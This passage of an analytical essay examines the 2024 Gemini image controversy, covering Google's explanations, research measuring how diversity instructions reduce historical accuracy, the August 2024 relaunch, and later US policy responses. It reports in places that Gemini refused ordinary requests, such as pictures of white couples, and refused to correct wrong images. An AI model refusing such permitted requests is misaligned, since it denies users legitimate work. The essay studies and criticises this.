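Albergotti published the memo with a short commentary arguing that the affair "isn't really about bias". As he understood it, nobody at Google had set out to make popes female or to equate Musk with Hitler. He thought the company had made fixable technical errors while trying to make its system less biased.

Albergotti's claim only seems to contradict Pichai's admission of bias, because Pichai was describing what Gemini produced and Albergotti was describing what its makers wanted. A system can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it, as Gemini did when it refused to depict white couples. Albergotti is less convincing on where the fault lay. He cleared the underlying models and blamed errors in "fine-tuning" and also "software guardrails that sit atop the model". Those are different mechanisms, so his explanation leaves the same uncertainty as Raghavan's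 "tuning".

He also thought the affair showed how fast Google was moving now that it had competitors to catch. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, likewise blamed a rushed rollout rather than "wokeness". Haste explains why nobody caught the errors before launch, but not why they went in one direction. A team short of time could just as easily have released a model that drew only white people.

When the complaints were only about pictures, Thompson had accused Google of distorting history because it feared bad press. Gemini's written answers changed his mind, because he reasoned that a company afraid of criticism does not usually let its product put forward contentious political opinions. He now blamed Google's culture. Drawing on Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, he argued that a successful company's assumptions harden until its own staff can't question them. He cited Microsoft, whose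 employees held a mock funeral for the iPhone in 2010 to celebrate a Windows phone that then failed. He thought Google's dominance in search had similarly protected employees who believed they should tell users what to think. He wanted those employees removed, along with the managers who had indulged them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai".

Thompson's theory covers both text and pictures, and it offers a reason why an error that Silver called "incredibly predictable" got through. But his evidence about the staff is indirect. He inferred a political programme from the consistency of Gemini's answers, which a single set of badly written guidelines could also produce, even if the people applying it had no such programme. Removing the chief executive would help only if the culture he oversaw was at fault.

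Om Malik, a San Francisco writer and investor, also called for new leadership. He had first asked in February 2023 whether Google needed a new chief executive, citing clumsy layoffs, antitrust trouble and Bard's error. TheWrap wrote that the affair was becoming "the worst moment of Pichai's tenure" and that morale at Google was plummeting. It cited one employee on morale, who said it was the worst he had ever seen.

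### Brin on testing

Sergey Brin was franker than either Raghavan or Pichai. "We definitely messed up on the image generation", he said at AGI House, a San Francisco venue. He attributed the mistake mostly to "not thorough testing" and thought people had been upset "for good reasons". On 4 March, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported his remarks.

For the images, this fits Raghavan's account, since proper testing would have exposed tuning that ignored context. But Pirate Wires' anonymous sources said the team had received warnings before launch. If they are right, Google had the information it needed and failed to act on it.

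Brin said of Gemini's written answers that Google did not know why the model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it to. Neither Raghavan's post nor Pichai's memo admits this. Raghavan gave two causes for the inaccurate images, but Pichai gave none, which may be because Google did not have an explanation for the written answers.

Brin added that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok, Musk's chatbot, deeply enough would also find answers that seem "far left". He offered no test results to support this claim. If he is right, Google's culture cannot be the whole explanation, and part of the lean probably comes from material or methods that AI companies share.

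He said that after the repairs Gemini should be "at least 80% better, of the test cases that we've covered". If Gemini had failed 50 of 100 test prompts, for example, an 80 percent improvement could mean that it now failed 10. But Google's engineers had presumably used many of the same prompts to guide their repairs, so the figure is a poor guide to how Gemini would do on other prompts.

### The layoffs and Jordan's letter

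The small round of trust and safety layoffs that Bloomberg reported came at the end of the week of the memo. The timing looked odd because Gemini still needed repair, but it does not show that the images led to the layoffs or that the layoffs were among the "structural changes" Pichai had promised.

On 2 March Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to Alphabet asking whether the White House had influenced Gemini. Republicans had long suspected that the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded with companies" to censor lawful speech. Goba (2025) reports in *House Republicans subpoena Google and YouTube parent* that the committee repeated this charge when it subpoenaed Alphabet a year later.

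Neither Raghavan nor Pichai had mentioned the government. Google also had its own reasons to vary the people in its pictures, as OpenAI had before it, so government pressure is not needed to explain what Gemini did. Jordan's question was still fair, but answering it would require correspondence between Google and the White House.

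## How the explanation and the promises held up, 2024 to 2026

### The relaunch of August 2024

Google announced the return of pictures of people on 28 August 2024, six months after a pause that Hassabis had hoped would last "a few weeks". It did so near the end of *New in Gemini*, a post about customised chatbots and Imagen 3, the successor to Imagen 2. Imagen 3 would reach all Gemini users over the coming days, but at first only Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise customers could use it to generate pictures of people, and only in English.

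Gemini would still not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. The ban on identifiable individuals probably covers a lifelike George Washington, but it does not cover an unnamed pope, Viking or German soldier, so Google was again offering the kind of picture that had gone wrong in February.

Google did not mention February in its post, but 9to5Google (2024) made the connection. Google wrote that it had worked on "technical improvements" along with "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles". These are close enough to Pichai's five promises to compare line by line.

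| Pichai's memo, February | Google's announcement, August |
|---|---|
| structural changes | no mention |
| updated product guidelines | "clear product principles" |
| improved launch processes | no mention, but a staged release |
| "robust evals and red-teaming" | better evaluation sets and red-teaming, without results |
| technical recommendations | "technical improvements", without details |

Outsiders could verify only that the release was staged, unlike the February launch. Releasing to fewer people first limits the damage when something goes wrong, but it does not prove that anyone approved the launch against stricter requirements.

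Google did explain one of its principles, that users "remain in control of the creative process" and can tell Gemini what to change in a picture. This matters because in February Gemini had drawn the wrong popes for Engadget's reporter and then refused to correct them. A system that accepts corrections will still make the first mistake, but the user can have it fixed.

Pichai had also told staff that Google would review what happened. Google did not mention a review in the August post or report any findings from one. It still had not explained what the "tuning" involved, or whether Gemini's chat model kept adding variety to users' prompts. The change of image model does not settle these questions, because the old model, Imagen 2, was probably not the source of the error.

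The six-month pause is weak evidence about what caused the fault. It might mean that the fault lay in something Google had trained, as Pirate Wires' anonymous sources said, rather than in a written instruction. It might equally mean that Google wanted to wait for Imagen 3, or that nobody there would risk a second embarrassment.

### What a diversity instruction does to historical pictures

Raghavan's claim that the tuning ignored context is easier to test than Pichai's promises, because researchers can add a diversity instruction to other image models and count the errors. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this during Gemini's pause, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*.

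To build a list of historical scenes with known participants, they first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, propose events and the types of people involved. They then used Wikipedia passages to label which racial groups or sexes took part and which were dominant. This produced 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Two annotators checked 130 of them by hand and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

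The researchers then asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw the participants' faces, with and without an added phrase. One such phrase asked for people from diverse racial groups. Software sorted each face into one of seven racial groups, and the researchers compared the groups in the picture with those in the historical record. They measured accuracy as the share of the seven groups that a picture correctly included or correctly left out. They also measured how many groups too many it contained, as a fraction of seven. Multiplying that fraction by seven gives the surplus in this table of DALL-E 3's results for race:

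| Request | Accuracy | Surplus groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| no added phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| diversity phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| diversity phrase plus historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy also fell with the same phrase, from 63.7 to 58.6 percent. The second phrase, which asked the model to imagine that anyone could hold the role irrespective of skin colour or race, lowered DALL-E 3's accuracy about as much as the first had.

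An average loss of eight points is smaller than the February screenshots would suggest. Many historical scenes did include several groups, and the phrase often didn't change the picture. Averaged over both phrases, 54.7 percent of the race cases became more diverse, and 63.8 percent of those, or about 35 percent of all race cases, became less accurate. This fits the mixed results reporters got from Gemini.

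DALL-E 3 drew 1.3 groups too many even without an added phrase, perhaps because of the prompt rewriting that Baum and Villasenor had found. If so, the experiment understates the effect of adding one. But Stable Diffusion 2, which doesn't rewrite prompts, started from about the same accuracy, so some of the errors must come from the image models or from the software that sorted the faces.

The paper's headline figure, a 181.66 percent increase in divergence from the real level of diversity, is less useful than the table. The figure matches the average of four increases for DALL-E 3. Two of these, both for sex, are around 300 percent because the starting value was so small. One row of the results for sex is identical for both image models, which looks like a copying error.

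To recover the lost accuracy, Wan and colleagues first had a language model reason "step by step" before it wrote the final prompt. This recovered most of the loss for race, but the model could still correctly work out that only men had taken part in an event and then plan to include women because the instruction asked for diversity. An instruction may have overridden relevant knowledge in Gemini in a similar way.

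A better method retrieved Wikipedia passages about the participants, had the language model summarise who they were, and added that summary to the prompt. This raised accuracy above the level DALL-E 3 had reached without any diversity phrase, but it was still under 70 percent, so supplying facts did not make the images reliably accurate.

### Too little variety as well as too much

Removing every diversity intervention could avoid Gemini's historical errors, but it would bring back the older problem of stereotyped pictures. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces DivBench, a test that penalises both faults. Of its 60 short prompts, 20 leave sex and race open (such as "farmer" and "ceo"), 20 imply a sex (such as "pope"), and 20 imply a race (such as "samurai"). The researchers generated 100 pictures for each prompt.

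They scored the pictures by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attributes shown that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct attributes that are shown. If a model draws only men for "ceo", its precision is 1 because men are a correct answer, but its recall is 1/2 because it has shown only one of the two correct answers. If it draws both men and women for "pope", its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/2. Gemini failed on precision in February, and Google had introduced the variety to improve recall.

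Nearly all the image models tested in DivBench had high precision. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which added the most variety but also most often added it where it didn't belong. Imagen 3, which Google adopted for the relaunch, rarely inserted a wrong attribute but showed much less variety than the open prompts allowed. Google had insisted throughout February 2024 that it wanted a range of people for such prompts, but Imagen 3 did not provide this by itself. Gemini might still have provided it by rewriting prompts, since DivBench tested the image model alone.

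Friedrich and colleagues then compared ways of adding variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5's images. One method nudged each picture towards a random sex or race regardless of the prompt, which spoiled prompts like "pope". Another asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, several times which sexes and origins fit the kind of person in the prompt, then wrote the majority answer into the prompt. This second method had the best precision and recall of the methods compared.

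It is also a form of prompt rewriting, the technique that Google had probably used. The comparison therefore supports Raghavan's diagnosis, because the difference between the good method and the bad one was a check on context. It also suggests that Dave Willner, formerly of OpenAI, was right that the problem could be solved but perhaps too pessimistic about the work involved, since asking a language model one extra question solved much of the problem.

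The test used only sixty prompts, and some of the labels are debatable, such as the assignment of a race to "olympic medal winner". Friedrich and colleagues are also unreliable on the history of the affair. They date the pause to 23 February, a day late, and blame Imagen 3 instead of Imagen 2. They also write that attempts to recalibrate the system led to the excessive refusals, but Raghavan did not give that order of events.

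Newer methods do not change the prompt. In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers of an image model that influence the sex or race of the person it draws. They ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different sex or race, copied the output of a single layer from one run into the other, and measured how much the picture changed. In FLUX.1-dev, an openly available model, four layers had most of the influence. They then learned a small adjustment for each of these layers and applied it early in the image generation process.

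They tested the method on 100 occupations and scored the balance between groups from 0, when only one group appears, to 1, when all groups appear equally often. For two groups, the score is twice the smaller group's share. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.084 for sex, so the rarer sex made up about 4 percent of the people. With the adjustments, it scored 0.600, which raised that share to 30 percent. On Stable Diffusion 3, the method added only 0.056 seconds per picture.

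These are large gains for pictures of present-day workers, but Gemini's German soldiers would also score well, since a model that drew the army of 1943 as an equal mixture of races would get full marks. Chen and colleagues write that an operator can adjust the strength of the correction for requests that depend on facts. Somebody still has to decide which requests those are, and they did not test historical figures. They also cite Gemini's pause as an example of stereotype bias, although the historical pictures came from an attempt to counter it.

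The experiments make Raghavan's account of the historical pictures more credible by showing that a short, bland instruction can cause such errors in a capable image model. They cannot confirm that such an instruction caused the errors in Gemini. Wan and colleagues wrote that the pause had prevented them from testing Gemini, and none of the researchers had access to Google's instructions or the prompts that Imagen 2 received. The ranking by skin tone that Margaret Mitchell had suggested could also have produced the same pictures.

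This work neither supports nor contradicts the other cause Raghavan gave, excessive caution, because all three teams scored pictures and none counted refusals. Measuring refusals would not be difficult, since a tester could request a couple of each ethnicity several hundred times, change nothing else in the prompt, and compare how often the system declines. Google could have done this before the relaunch, but it gave no refusal rates in the August announcement.

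### The government's version

Meanwhile, American politicians were settling on their own explanations. On 13 March 2025, a year after his first letter about Gemini, Jim Jordan wrote to Alphabet and 15 other companies. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* reports that he asked for all their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, the request went back five years and covered discussions of "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination".

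Engadget called these demands subpoenas, which would have made them compulsory. The House Judiciary Committee's official list, *Letters*, records them as letters and shows a separate subpoena to Alphabet, about an alleged censorship campaign, a week earlier. Jordan also wrote to a wide range of companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the data-analysis software company Palantir, neither of which had produced anything like Gemini's images of popes. His letters show that he suspected officials had influenced Google's tuning, but they are not evidence that this happened.

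Vice President JD Vance was more direct. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* quoted his complaint that Google's images were telling Americans "that George Washington was Black". The Sun observed that "woke AI" had replaced algorithmic discrimination as the problem the White House and Congress wanted to fix.

President Donald Trump turned the complaint into policy on 23 July 2025 with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that "one major AI model" had altered the race or sex of Vikings, popes and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. The order names no company, but the description fits Gemini. He also wrote that "another" model had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while accepting the same request for other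 races. This closely resembles reports of Gemini's refusals, so he may have counted one product twice.

Trump also gave a cause, writing that the model had changed the figures because it was "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). He and Raghavan agree that the variety came from something the developers added on purpose, but they differ on why it led to inaccurate images. In Raghavan's account, Google's staff did not think about cases where a range of people would be wrong, whereas Trump described a system that ranked diversity above accuracy.

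Trump offered no evidence for that ranking. The best support for it comes from the warnings that Pirate Wires' sources described, because ignoring a warning is in effect a choice. The experiments slightly favour Raghavan on this point. In Wan and colleagues' study, a single phrase about diversity reduced accuracy even though nobody had instructed the model to give accuracy less priority. Trump's word "trained" also goes beyond the public evidence, since a written instruction could have had the same effect.

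Trump did not mention in the order the government pressure that Jordan suspected, and blamed only the way the model was built.

The order tells federal agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes giving priority to "historical accuracy". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to diversify every picture might well break this rule if a court or agency considered it ideological, but it might be acceptable if the developer disclosed it.

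But the order defines a large language model as one that produces "natural-language responses", so its leading example, a set of pictures, falls outside its main requirement. Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, covered image generators in guidance issued on 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It told agencies buying such tools to use the guidance "where practicable" when deciding which documents to request. Gemini, which combines a language model with an image model, is a mixed case.

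For language models the guidance is stricter. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask every seller for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, the system or its data
- materials that help people use the product properly
- a way for users to report biased answers

An agency may also ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, bias test results and details of the seller's red-teaming. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, in which case Trump's order requires the seller to pay for removing the system. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

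The optional requests come closest to what Raghavan left out. If an instruction caused the inaccurate historical pictures, a buyer who had seen Gemini's standing instructions in February 2024 might have found it in an afternoon. The four compulsory items would probably not have revealed it. A usage policy describes what customers may do, and the general assurances about red-teaming in Google's own launch posts had revealed little. In Lawfare in March, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

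Complaints about Gemini's written answers also continued into 2026, although Pichai's promise to fix the problem "at scale" had covered them. In March Fox News reported that the author Wynton Hall had asked Gemini's research feature which senators had made statements that violated its hate speech policies. It named several Republicans and no Democrats. Fox News reviewed a recording of the exchange, so the result appears genuine, but one answer is not enough to support Hall's broader claim of a deeply ingrained bias against conservatives. Testing that claim would require asking matched questions about both parties many times. Vought's guidance gives a similar method as an example, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics".
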